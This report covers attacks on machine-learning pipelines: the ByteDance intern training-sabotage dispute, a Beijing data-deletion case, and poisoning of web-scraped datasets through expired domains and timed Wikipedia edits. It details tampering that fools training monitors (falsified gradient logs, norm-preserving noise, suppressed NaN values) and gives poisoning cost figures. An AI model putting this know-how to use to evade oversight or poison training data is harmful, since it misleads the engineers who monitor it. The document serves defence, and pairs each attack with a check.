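# Threats to MLOps pipelines: tampering with data engineering, model training and tuning, and performance monitoring

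## What an MLOps pipeline is and who can tamper with it

Machine-learning operations (MLOps) is the set of tools and routines organisations use to prepare data, train and tune machine-learning models, deploy them and monitor their performance. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 2015. MLOps grew out of DevOps, the practice of automating the steps between writing software and running it. Machine learning needs further steps because a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, and its performance can decline even if nobody changes it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore names continuous training as the practice that MLOps adds to DevOps.

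An MLOps pipeline is an automated series of steps that takes in data, trains and tests a model, and then deploys, monitors and retrains it. Someone who wants the model to fail, either generally or in one particular way, can interfere at any step.

### One model's way through the pipeline

A hypothetical bank scores every card payment for fraud risk and retrains the scoring model every Monday. Its pipeline follows the stages in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide published in August 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

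The work starts with data engineering, which means collecting, cleaning, labelling, transforming and mixing the data used to train the model. Payment records come from the bank's own systems and perhaps from a card network. Each past payment needs a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", and the bank gets most of its labels from customers' complaints and its analysts' decisions. A program then computes the features, which are the model's inputs, such as the number of payments in the past hour or how the amount compares with what the customer usually spends. The model receives only these features, so an error in the program that computes them affects every later stage.

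In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's scores match the labels as closely as they can. Before training starts, somebody has to choose a few settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the strength of regularisation (how heavily the algorithm penalises complicated models). Tuning means training models with different hyperparameter values and keeping the values that score best on the validation set, which is data the bank has kept out of training for this purpose.

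The winning model goes to an approval gate, which Patel and colleagues describe as a mix of automatic performance tests and manual review. A model that passes enters the model registry, which stores approved versions for deployment. The serving system loads the model file from the registry and scores live payments. When a score exceeds a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst.

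From then on, the bank monitors the running system, which records telemetry such as logs, metrics and traces. A drift detector compares recent payments with an earlier sample, called the reference window, to see whether the data have changed. If something looks wrong, the bank can retrain the model or roll back to an earlier version from the registry. In continuous training, retraining runs automatically on data gathered in use, so the output of the last stage becomes the input of the first.

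### How an error passes from stage to stage

Each program in this chain reads the previous one's output and has little means of checking it. The training program processes a row marked "legitimate" the same way whether an analyst or an intruder applied the label. The deployment program fetches whichever file the registry lists as approved. Signatures and provenance records can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not whether the data used to produce it were accurate.

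The validation set gives the bank limited protection because it comes from the same records as the training data. A systematic error in those records appears in both sets, so a model that has learned the error scores well for reproducing it. OpenSSF also describes a more direct attack, in which someone puts corrupted records into the validation or test data so that an inaccurate model passes.

In another of its scenarios, the attacker tampers with data engineering without altering any records. A configuration file sets the pipeline to take equal amounts of data from two sources, and the attacker changes the ratio to 70:30 in favour of the less carefully cleaned one. The model gets worse, but the usual checks may find nothing because both sources have already passed validation.

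Monitoring, the last stage of the pipeline, determines when a model is retrained or rolled back, so it is a target in its own right. An attacker who can make a healthy model look faulty may be able to trigger retraining just after adding their own records to the data, or get the bank to return to an older, weaker version. An attacker can also keep a faulty model in service by making it look healthy.

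### Why the correct answers arrive late

A bank can monitor a fraud detector by comparing its decisions with which payments turned out to be fraudulent, but for much of the fraud that matters, this takes weeks. The cardholder has to notice a strange payment on the monthly statement and dispute it, and the bank has to investigate before it can label the payment.

The delay is also uneven. When the detector stops a payment, an analyst can ring the customer the same day. When it lets a fraud through, the bank has to wait for a complaint. Early figures therefore flatter the model, and they can hide much of a decline. Suppose that 1,000 frauds happen each week, that the detector normally catches 800 of them, and that customers report a quarter of the missed ones within seven days. (The numbers are for illustration only.) A week later the bank knows of 800 caught frauds and 50 missed ones:

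- apparent recall, the share of known frauds that the detector caught: 800 / 850, or about 94%
- true recall: 800 / 1,000, or 80%

Suppose someone then tampers with the model so that it catches only 600. A week later, the bank knows of 600 caught and 100 missed, so apparent recall is 600 / 700, or about 86%. True recall has fallen by 20 percentage points, but apparent recall has fallen by only about 8. A manager could easily attribute the smaller drop to a new scam or a holiday week. If the remaining complaints take six weeks to arrive, the bank will have retrained the model six times by then.

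When the bank retrains the model, it can wait until the labels are final, but then it trains on older fraud. If it instead uses recent payments and counts those nobody has disputed yet as legitimate, some of the frauds that the model missed enter the training data as examples of legitimate payments.

In the meantime the bank has to rely on indirect signals, such as the share of payments it blocks, the distribution of the model's scores, the averages of the features, the number of missing values, and the response times. None of these measures whether the model's answers are right. They also move very little if an attacker targets only a few payments. Letting five frauds a week through, out of 1,000, barely changes any weekly average.

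### Four positions from which to attack

What an attacker can do depends mostly on the access they start with. Most attackers are outsiders who contribute data or queries, authors of compromised software dependencies, holders of stolen credentials, or insiders.

An outsider has no login to the pipeline and no code running inside it. Most outsiders are customers of the bank. Customers generate the data, and they can learn something about the model by making payments and seeing which ones the bank declines. They can also influence labels by disputing good payments or by leaving bad ones undisputed on accounts they control. They cannot read the training set, choose a hyperparameter or replace a file in the registry. This access is enough for some forms of poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios,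 the attacker feeds in plausible records that pass the security checks, and the model drifts further from its intended behavior with each retraining.

A firm that supplies the bank with data or labels is also an outsider, though it has slightly more access than a customer. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mentions the outside firms that organisations hire to label private datasets. Someone at such a firm can change the labels directly, whereas a customer can only influence them through complaints.

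An attacker can also get into a pipeline through a compromised software dependency, a package that other software needs in order to run. A training program typically uses a great many dependencies written by strangers. Malicious code in one of them runs inside the bank's own training job with that job's permissions, so it can read the data, and it can change the feature table or the model file if the job can write to them. Patel and colleagues describe a case involving PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Attackers uploaded a package to the public Python repository under the name of one of PyTorch's dependencies. Routine updates installed it on many users' machines, and it sent system information and login keys to the attackers. The account does not mention any tampering with the victims' models. The attacker usually writes the code before knowing whose pipeline will run it, so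 making a precise change to one bank's fraud model is harder than theft or general damage.

Another possible attacker is someone with stolen credentials, such as a password, an access token or a key that one program uses to log in to another. This attacker can do whatever the account is allowed to do. A data scientist's token might allow changes to the training data, and the deployment system's key might allow the approved model to be swapped for another. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the current data file of the same catalogue, lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines among the places an intruder may move to after getting in. It adds that legitimate credentials make intruders harder to detect. Patel and colleagues cite work by IBM's X-Force security team on three commercial platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI, where an attacker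 with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models.

An insider already has credentials, as well as knowledge that credentials alone don't provide, such as the score a model needs to pass the approval gate or which charts people actually check. OpenSSF attributes the scenarios that depend on timing to insiders. In one, an insider replaces a model's starting weights just before a scheduled retraining. In another, an insider swaps a verified model for a compromised one just before deployment to production. An insider may also be authorized to change the learning rate, and a deliberately harmful choice can look like an ordinary bad guess.

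Attackers can move beyond these starting positions. A phishing email can give an outsider credentials, and a malicious package can collect keys that its author lacked. Patel and colleagues build their threat model around such a progression, from an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, to one with partial inside knowledge, to one with full access to models, data and telemetry.

### What the threat catalogues count as evidence

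Several organisations have tried to list what can go wrong at each stage. Their lists are useful for finding gaps in a defence, but the organisations differ a good deal in what they accept as evidence.

OpenSSF's guide takes the ten machine-learning threats published in 2023 by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web-security risks, and assigns them to nine stages: planning and design, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous integration (automatic testing of each change to the code), continuous deployment, continuous training, model serving, and monitoring. All ten are assigned to planning. Supply-chain attacks appear at every stage except monitoring. Data poisoning appears at planning, data engineering, pipeline development and testing, continuous training, and monitoring. Each entry includes an "example of attack" that is invented rather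 than drawn from a real incident. Some of these attacks may well have happened, but readers can't tell which from the guide, so its whole list has to count as hypothetical.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, possible countermeasures and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" label for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, where hired or in-house attackers test a defence, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The September 2025 version held 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

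Patel and colleagues base their survey on ATLAS. They sort attack techniques into three groups: design and setup, model development and evaluation, and operations. They aim to separate threats that have materialised from those that remain theoretical. The survey's January 2026 version lists 29 techniques in a table and gives a validating case for 26 of them. The three without one are flooding a system with junk data to waste analysts' time, extracting a language model's hidden instructions, and stealing information through the interface users query a model through. Eight of the 29, including phishing and stolen passwords, overlap with conventional computer crime.

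The figure of 26 rests on 21 separate cases, because five of them are each used for two techniques. The cases also vary widely. In the ShadowRay campaign, intruders took over more than 5,000 servers running machine-learning workloads. PoisonGPT is a language model that researchers altered to show it could be done. The case given for training-data poisoning is an academic experiment. All of them are listed in one column headed "empirical validation". Comparing some of the entries with MITRE's labels shows how much that heading covers.

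| Technique | Case given by Patel and colleagues | Label given by MITRE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eroding a model's integrity with adversarial data | Misleading malware samples sent to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service | Realized |
| Full access to a model | Malicious code that researchers hid in neural networks | Demonstrated |
| Overloading an AI service | Excessive queries to MathGPT, a mathematics chatbot | Demonstrated |
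| Stealing information through the query interface | None | Realized |

The last row is a plain disagreement. The survey's own introduction mentions a possible example of the missing case, the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model by querying OpenAI's models without permission.

MITRE's labels are also imprecise. Stealing information through the query interface is labelled Realized, but only one of its three sub-techniques, copying a model, has that label. The other two, working out whether a given record was in the training data and reconstructing the data, are labelled Feasible. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or its labels, whether they come through a supplier or from an intruder, and PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, shows it as Realized. Inserting a backdoor trigger is only Demonstrated. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that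 appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. So although attackers have poisoned training data, that does not mean anyone has caught them using a backdoor.

A bank cannot use a catalogue of this kind to estimate how often an attack happens, because these catalogues contain neither the number of attacks nor the number of pipelines exposed to them. An attack is labelled Realized after one incident, and further incidents do not change the label. Counting entries does not help either. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies and a change to monthly releases, after a project whose contributors included JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds. That growth reflects how many people were submitting cases at least as much as what attackers were doing.

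Counting mentions in the literature is no better, because it measures what people were writing about. Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, found only 13 sources that met their criteria, 12 of them blog posts and other non-academic texts. Six mention data poisoning, four mention malicious insiders, and one mentions failure to notice that a model's performance has dropped in use.

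Another difficulty is that a catalogue can only record attacks that victims notice and publish. If *n* attacks happen in a year, and victims notice a share *d* of them and publish a share *p* of those they notice, a catalogue can contain at most about *n* × *d* × *p*. Ten published cases could mean 20 attacks, if victims noticed half and published all of those, or 10,000 attacks, if victims noticed one in a hundred and published a tenth of those. The share that victims notice probably also varies with the type of attack. Hijacked servers run up a bill that somebody asks about, whereas a fraud detector that an attack has made slightly worse looks like one that needs retraining.

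## The disputed sabotage of model training at ByteDance in 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with colleagues' training jobs. Tian admits that he interfered. He had worked since 2021 on the company's commercial technology team, which developed image and video generators.

ByteDance sued Tian that November. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a news report on Tian's later start-up, says the company sought 8 million yuan in damages (about US$1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The first-instance court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claims for the 8 million yuan and an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The same outlet reports that Tian also lost all his intern pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three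 years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the lost pay may be part of that sum rather than a separate loss. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. No ruling seems to have come out since.

Accounts still differ on how much Tian did, for how long and to whom. 字母榜's article *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares these accounts, notes that the court has not published its judgment.

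### Three accounts of the same events

In October 2024, ByteDance said publicly that the incident had affected only its commercial technology team's internal research, not its online services or main large models. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026), the company called rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in training) and losses above US$10 million badly exaggerated. On 5 November, it made a more specific accusation in a notice to all staff.

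Tian gave his account on a podcast released on 12 October 2026, days after news that investors had put almost US$30 million into his start-up. According to 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), former colleagues responded less than 13 hours later with a public statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters. They described damage to LlamaGen, a small image-generation project led by an intern, and Goku, a much larger video-generation project that began in April 2024.

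| | ByteDance's notice, November 2024 | Tian, October 2026 | Former colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Method | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Stopped or stalled jobs by hand, about five times, with a program he had GPT write | Altered model weights and the source code of PyTorch, and killed processes at random |
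| Whose work | The team's research projects | One other intern's jobs | LlamaGen and Goku |
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared out its resources | To stop an intern who was shutting down other people's jobs | His own project was short of GPUs |

The colleagues gave their account under their own names. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of them and found that two are joint first authors on Goku, while 字母榜 counts five named people. They were there, and making a false accusation could do them considerable harm, but they are also the injured party and chose which pieces of code to publish.

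ByteDance's notice doesn't fit either of the other accounts well. It contradicts Tian on how long the interference lasted, and "altered code" suggests more than stopping a few jobs. But the company claimed only June and July, though it was about to sue and had good reason to claim the longest period it could prove. The alleged attack on LlamaGen in March has the weakest support, because the notice doesn't mention it and the colleagues reconstructed it afterwards from a record of code changes.

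Tian's account also has problems. 虎嗅 describes a screenshot that circulated in October 2024, in which he reportedly said that someone else had altered the code and shifted the blame onto him, but on the podcast he denied ever having blamed anyone else. He also says he wanted the other intern's excess GPUs to go back to the rest of the team, which is hard to reconcile with part of his method. Stopping a job releases its GPUs, but a stalled job can keep holding them idle. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the most detailed retelling of the colleagues' statement and a hostile one, similarly argues that the alleged tampering would have wasted computing time without freeing any for others. It adds that LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs in March, so there was no monopoly to protest.

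Chinese newspapers and social media call the affair a "poisoning", a word Tian objects to. His objection is reasonable even if the colleagues' account is true, because they mostly allege changes to software, not to training data. Only the alleged damage to LlamaGen is close to poisoning.

### What the alleged changes would do

In each training cycle, the program fetches a batch of examples and measures the model's error on them, called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. When many GPUs train one model, each usually holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs average their gradients before updating the weights, so the copies stay identical.

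The colleagues allege changes at almost every point in this cycle. No court is known to have confirmed any of them, but all are technically plausible, and researchers have built malicious training software in experiments.

**Text features.** To draw a picture from a written description, LlamaGen relied on a separate language model, flan-t5-xxl, which turned each description into a list of numbers, its text feature. The colleagues published what they present as a code change that Tian submitted in March 2024. As 字母榜 describes it, the code mixed random noise into the language model's weights and then scaled the result back to its original size. If *w* is the original list of numbers, *e* is the noise, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w* (the square root of the sum of its squares), the altered list is

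*w′* = (*w* + *e*) × ‖*w*‖ / ‖*w* + *e*‖

The length of *w′* is exactly ‖*w*‖, so a monitor that tracks only length would not detect the change in direction, which carries the meaning. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given list of numbers, so adding noise as long as *w* lowers the cosine similarity between *w* and *w′* from 1 to about 0.71. Noise three times as long lowers it to about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated. Z Finance writes that the mean and variance also stayed normal, but this would be true only if the numbers in *w* averaged roughly zero.

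Training on such features produces no error messages, but the model never learns to connect words with pictures. According to Z Finance, LlamaGen's lead researcher spent weeks adjusting the settings of the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the weights) and checking the storage system. Training recovered once the researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the language model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Nobody found out at the time what had been wrong with the old copy.

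Retellings differ on whether the noise went into the language model's weights or into text features already saved on a shared disk, and the right check depends on which it was. Anyone could have checked the weights by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte does, with the hash of the published file. The saved features had no public original, so someone would have had to recompute a few hundred of them with a clean copy of the model and compare the directions of the old and new vectors. A signature from whoever made the features would not have helped because, according to 虎嗅, LlamaGen got them from Tian.

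When a model is trained on many GPUs, a PyTorch component called the distributed sampler decides which examples each process receives. Every process shuffles the full list with the same random seed, which gives them all the same order, and then takes its own share. With 100 processes, the third takes items 3, 103, 203 and so on. The colleagues say they found a version that used the current time in nanoseconds as the seed. Each process would then have shuffled the list differently, so some examples would have gone to more than one process and others to none.

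If *N* processes each take a random 1/*N* of the data, the probability that none of them takes a given example is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37% when *N* is large. About 26% of examples would come up at least twice. An example would practically never come up dozens of times in a single pass, although Z Finance writes that some came up that often. These figures assume that every machine had the altered sampler. If only one in a hundred had it, each pass would miss about 1% of the examples.

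A model can learn reasonably well from random draws of this kind, so the greater damage was probably to troubleshooting. An engineer who suspects a bug will often rerun the job with the same seed to see whether it fails at the same step. This test is useless when the clock sets the seed, because no two runs use the same data in the same order. An engineer who thinks to look for the tampering can find it easily by starting the same job twice, stopping each run after a few steps, and comparing the lists of examples that each process received.

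In its simplest form, a training update changes the weights *w* to *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss and *η* is the learning rate, a small number. Z Finance describes a script that replaced the minus sign with a plus on some machines and for some parts of the model, so that the model moved towards a higher loss. After one such step, the affected copy of the model differs from the others by 2*ηg*. The machine then computes its next gradient from the wrong weights, and that gradient enters the average that every machine uses. The whole run slowly deteriorates and may eventually break down, even if 99 out of 100 machines run correct code.

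The copies should be identical, so hashing each one every few hundred steps would have exposed the reversal almost at once and identified the machine. Very large models are often split across machines, which may leave no second copy to compare. In that case, an engineer can save one gradient, repeat the update on a trusted computer and check that the result matches.

Occasionally a batch produces a huge gradient that could wreck the model. A clipping function prevents this by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit. It also returns the gradient's original length, which engineers usually plot on a dashboard to monitor the run's health. According to 虎嗅, the colleagues found a version that doubled the gradient every time while the logged figures stayed normal. For example, if the limit were 1 and the true length 0.8, the dashboard would show 0.8, but the optimiser would receive a gradient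 of length 1.6, which is over the limit.

The doubling may have done less harm than it appears. The scripts that Z Finance describes target AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so constant doubling nearly cancels out. But when the doubling starts, for instance after a restart, the running average takes time to catch up, and until it does the weights move up to twice as far as they should at each step.

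The falsified reading is the more serious part, because engineers monitor a training run through numbers that the training program computes, and anyone who can edit the program can edit the numbers. Engineers can avoid relying on these numbers with a known-answer test, in which they give the clipping function a gradient of length 10 and a limit of 1, then use separate code to check whether the result has length 1. They have to run the test more than once on every machine, since an attacker can make the fault intermittent.

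Z Finance describes another script that replaced "not a number" values with zeros whenever a saved model was loaded. Calculations produce these values when they break down, and the values normally spread until the run visibly fails. Because the script removed this warning sign, engineers could spend days training a model that was already ruined. A separate program that counted such values in each saved file before the training program opened it would have detected the damage.

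The colleagues also accuse Tian of faking progress on his own project. He led the work to extend VAR, an image-generation method, to produce images from written descriptions, which used more than 1,000 GPUs. The colleagues say that the demonstration he set up for them to test each day actually ran PixArt, an open-source model, and added the word "City" to every request so that nobody could match its pictures with PixArt's. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. Tian had not responded to the allegation by mid-October 2026. It concerns the internal extension, not the published VAR paper, which won a best-paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. A demonstration server that loads only files whose hashes match those recorded by the training job would make such a swap much harder.

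### Why engineers would blame the hardware

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. 虎嗅 cites the paper on Meta's large language model Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. That is about one interruption every three hours, or roughly one per 2,100 GPU-days. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 800 GPUs would stop unexpectedly every 2.6 days and a run on 300 about once a week.

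Z Finance reports that Goku's cluster had about 100 machines with several hundred GPUs. The colleagues say that Goku's training at first broke down every day or two. This is only somewhat worse than the Llama 3 rate, at which 800 GPUs would have a failure every 2.6 days on average and, by chance, five or more failures in about one week in eight. A team starting up a new cluster would have little reason to suspect a colleague. Later, according to the same statement, training could barely run for two or three hours. That is about 25 times the expected failure rate, which is far too high to be chance, but a faulty network switch or a bug in new software could still explain it.

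An attacker can also choose a failure rate that looks natural. The colleagues say that Tian's directory held four files named 18, 19, 20 and 21, which corresponded to probabilities from 2⁻¹⁸ (1 in 262,144) to 2⁻²¹ (1 in about 2.1 million). When the GPUs averaged their gradients, a process would, with the chosen probability, act as if it did not belong to the group, and the others would wait for it until the job timed out. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine with eight GPUs has the altered code, that each GPU takes part in one such exchange per step, and that a step takes five seconds. On average, the job would hang after about 33,000 steps, or just under two days, at 2⁻¹⁸ and after about 15 days at 2⁻²¹.

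The symptoms Z Finance describes would also lead an engineer to suspect the hardware. One machine in a hundred would produce absurd values while the others ran normally, but it would pass when engineers took it out of the cluster and tested it alone. They discussed whether the network was losing data or PyTorch was rounding numbers badly. During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. The colleagues said that Tian was in the group chat, attended the meetings, and changed his code based on what the others planned to examine next.

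Engineers can distinguish between the two explanations by leaving the suspect machine in place, wiping it and reinstalling all its software from a clean copy. If the fault disappears, the hardware probably wasn't the cause. Tian admits only to killing jobs, and for those the operating system can record which account sent the stop signal. Engineers can take both steps without already suspecting sabotage.

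Some of Goku's failures surely had causes other than sabotage, and the colleagues' statement cannot establish whether Tian caused more than the handful he admits, or how many. The best evidence would be Goku's failure rate in August 2024, after the team had removed the altered files. A sharp drop would support the colleagues' account more strongly than any description of the scripts.

### How the tampering came to light

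The colleagues' account of the discovery, as retold by 字母榜, begins on the morning of 30 July 2024. A team member looking into the failures opened the software environment on one of the training machines and found the altered sampler. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in to it. When the team leader asked Tian why, he said he had wanted to study the code. Nobody had more direct evidence, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day.

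On 31 July another colleague found many scripts in Tian's personal directory, with names such as "kill" and "clip_grad". The team dropped its other work to compare them with the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him, and the company dismissed him in August. Tian agrees that he lost his access quickly after the company found him out. He says he explained everything in an online meeting at the end of July and apologised to everyone there.

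If the colleagues are right, two or three months of monitoring the training runs revealed less than a single inspection of the installed files. A company could have checked those files routinely and much earlier. PyTorch's developers publish each release, so a company can hash every file in its approved copy and compare each machine's files against that list daily. According to 字母榜, the scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files and then restored the old modification times, owners and permissions. A check of dates alone would miss such changes, but a hash depends on the file's contents. Comparing hashes would have exposed the sampler, the clipping function and any other altered PyTorch file, whatever its effect on training. The comparison should run from outside the machine, because someone with administrator rights could also alter the checking program.

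Companies can also start every job from a fresh, read-only copy of the software, and refuse interns and most other people administrator rights on shared machines. 凤凰网科技 similarly concludes that a team sharing code and a cluster can't rely on trust alone to enforce permissions and trace faults. These measures would not have protected LlamaGen, where the alleged damage was in a model or data file. They also would not have stopped the hidden channel the colleagues describe, through which training jobs ran commands left as text on a shared disk. To stop that channel, the company would have needed to control who could write to the disk and to log which programs each job started.

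### The Beijing deletion case

Shortly after Tian's dismissal, an engineer at another Beijing company did much cruder damage, and Chinese courts treated him far more harshly. The best report is *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026), written for the *Legal Daily* with information from the district prosecutors. The engineer, called Wang in the report, worked in a department that used AI to make short dramas. In July and August 2024, the company moved the department to a new computing cluster. It told staff three times that they had to move their data and would lose permission to use the old cluster. Wang replied that he had received the message.

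At about four in the afternoon on 3 September, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his previous username and password. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he opened that of the AI games department and tried to list its files. When the system was slow to respond, he gave up and used the highest administrator rights to run a command to delete everything in the folder without asking for confirmation. Then he went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed the problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the command.

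The folder held the games department's models and their training data. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) adds that the models turned text into 3D objects and rendered images, and that about 89 terabytes of data were affected. 张 and 张 report that the department stopped all development for almost 20 days before recovering most of the deleted data, although some accounts describe all of it as lost. An audit put the cost at more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing time.

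Wang said he had deleted the data by mistake, believing the company had abandoned the old cluster. The prosecutors rejected this explanation because of his chat messages. He had agreed to use the company's data and GPUs to train models for an outside acquaintance, and the two had discussed the work on the morning of the deletion. The prosecutors concluded that he was clearing space for a model he needed for this private job. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 June 2026, finding the facts clear and the evidence sufficient, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

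Wang received almost six years in prison for a loss of about 200,000 yuan, while ByteDance claimed about forty times as much from Tian and won 500,000 yuan in a civil court. The comparison is rough because one case is criminal and the other civil, but the two kinds of damage also leave very different evidence. Wang ran one command from his own computer, the files disappeared, and auditors could add up what it cost to restore them. Covert tampering leaves a long series of failures, some with natural causes, and the victim has to show which ones the attacker caused before anyone can estimate the loss.

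The company in Wang's case could have prevented the deletion with ordinary access control. It had told staff that they were no longer allowed to use the old cluster, but Wang's old password still worked and let him delete another department's files. Closing the accounts on the day of the move would have kept him out. An alert for mass deletions could have let staff stop the command within minutes, and a backup his account could not access would have spared the games department most of the recovery work.

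## Poisoning the web pages from which training data are collected

Tian and Wang both had company accounts, but an outsider can reach the data engineering stage if the training data come from the open web, because anyone can publish there and collection programs rarely check who did. The makers of large image and language models get much of their data from the web. Most of the evidence on this kind of poisoning comes from researchers' experiments, but some opponents of AI have recently begun using a crude form of it.

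### Buying the address of a listed image

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. A user gets whatever each address returns at that time, which may be months or years after the maintainer saw the image. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits this delay "split-view poisoning".

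The cheapest way to carry it out was to buy expired domains. A website's owner rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can take it over and serve any picture at the old addresses. The attacker needs no login and no skill beyond running a website, but can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and 2023, including these six:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
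|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year, and in LAION-400M that share is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was already exposed when it was released on 30 August 2022. Because collecting it had taken nearly a year, 0.1% of its images were by then on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

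To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They returned an error message each time.)

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a particular photo for an apple, for example, they chose 1,000 images in the dataset that had captions mentioning apples and were hosted on cheap domains, and replaced each with that photo. This changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model mislabeled the chosen photo in six of ten such attempts. In a second test, a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

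There was no sign that anyone had actually carried out this attack. In CC-3M, only one domain hosting more than ten images had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. A check of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M also found nothing malicious.

Hashes, the file fingerprints that would have exposed altered software at ByteDance, also expose altered images. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

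The check stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images that websites have resized or recompressed, as they often do. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all presumably harmless. Carlini and colleagues say the LAION-400M maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

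A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance advises users of web datasets to verify hashes of the raw data.

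### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers collect Wikipedia's text from full snapshots that it publishes, because it forbids them to collect the live pages. It started the snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the page is copied. But if the edit is there when the copying program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

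Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict this moment. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, at almost the same speed each time, and Wikipedia published the start times. If *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot, *s*₀ the start of the previous one and *s* the time at which the previous one reached a given article, the new snapshot should reach that article at about

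*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*s* − *s*₀)

If the previous snapshot took 14 hours to reach an article, an attacker would time the edit for about 14 hours after the new one starts. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by up to 30 minutes. A false edit therefore had to survive for about an hour, and 32% of the edits that editors eventually reversed had lasted longer than that.

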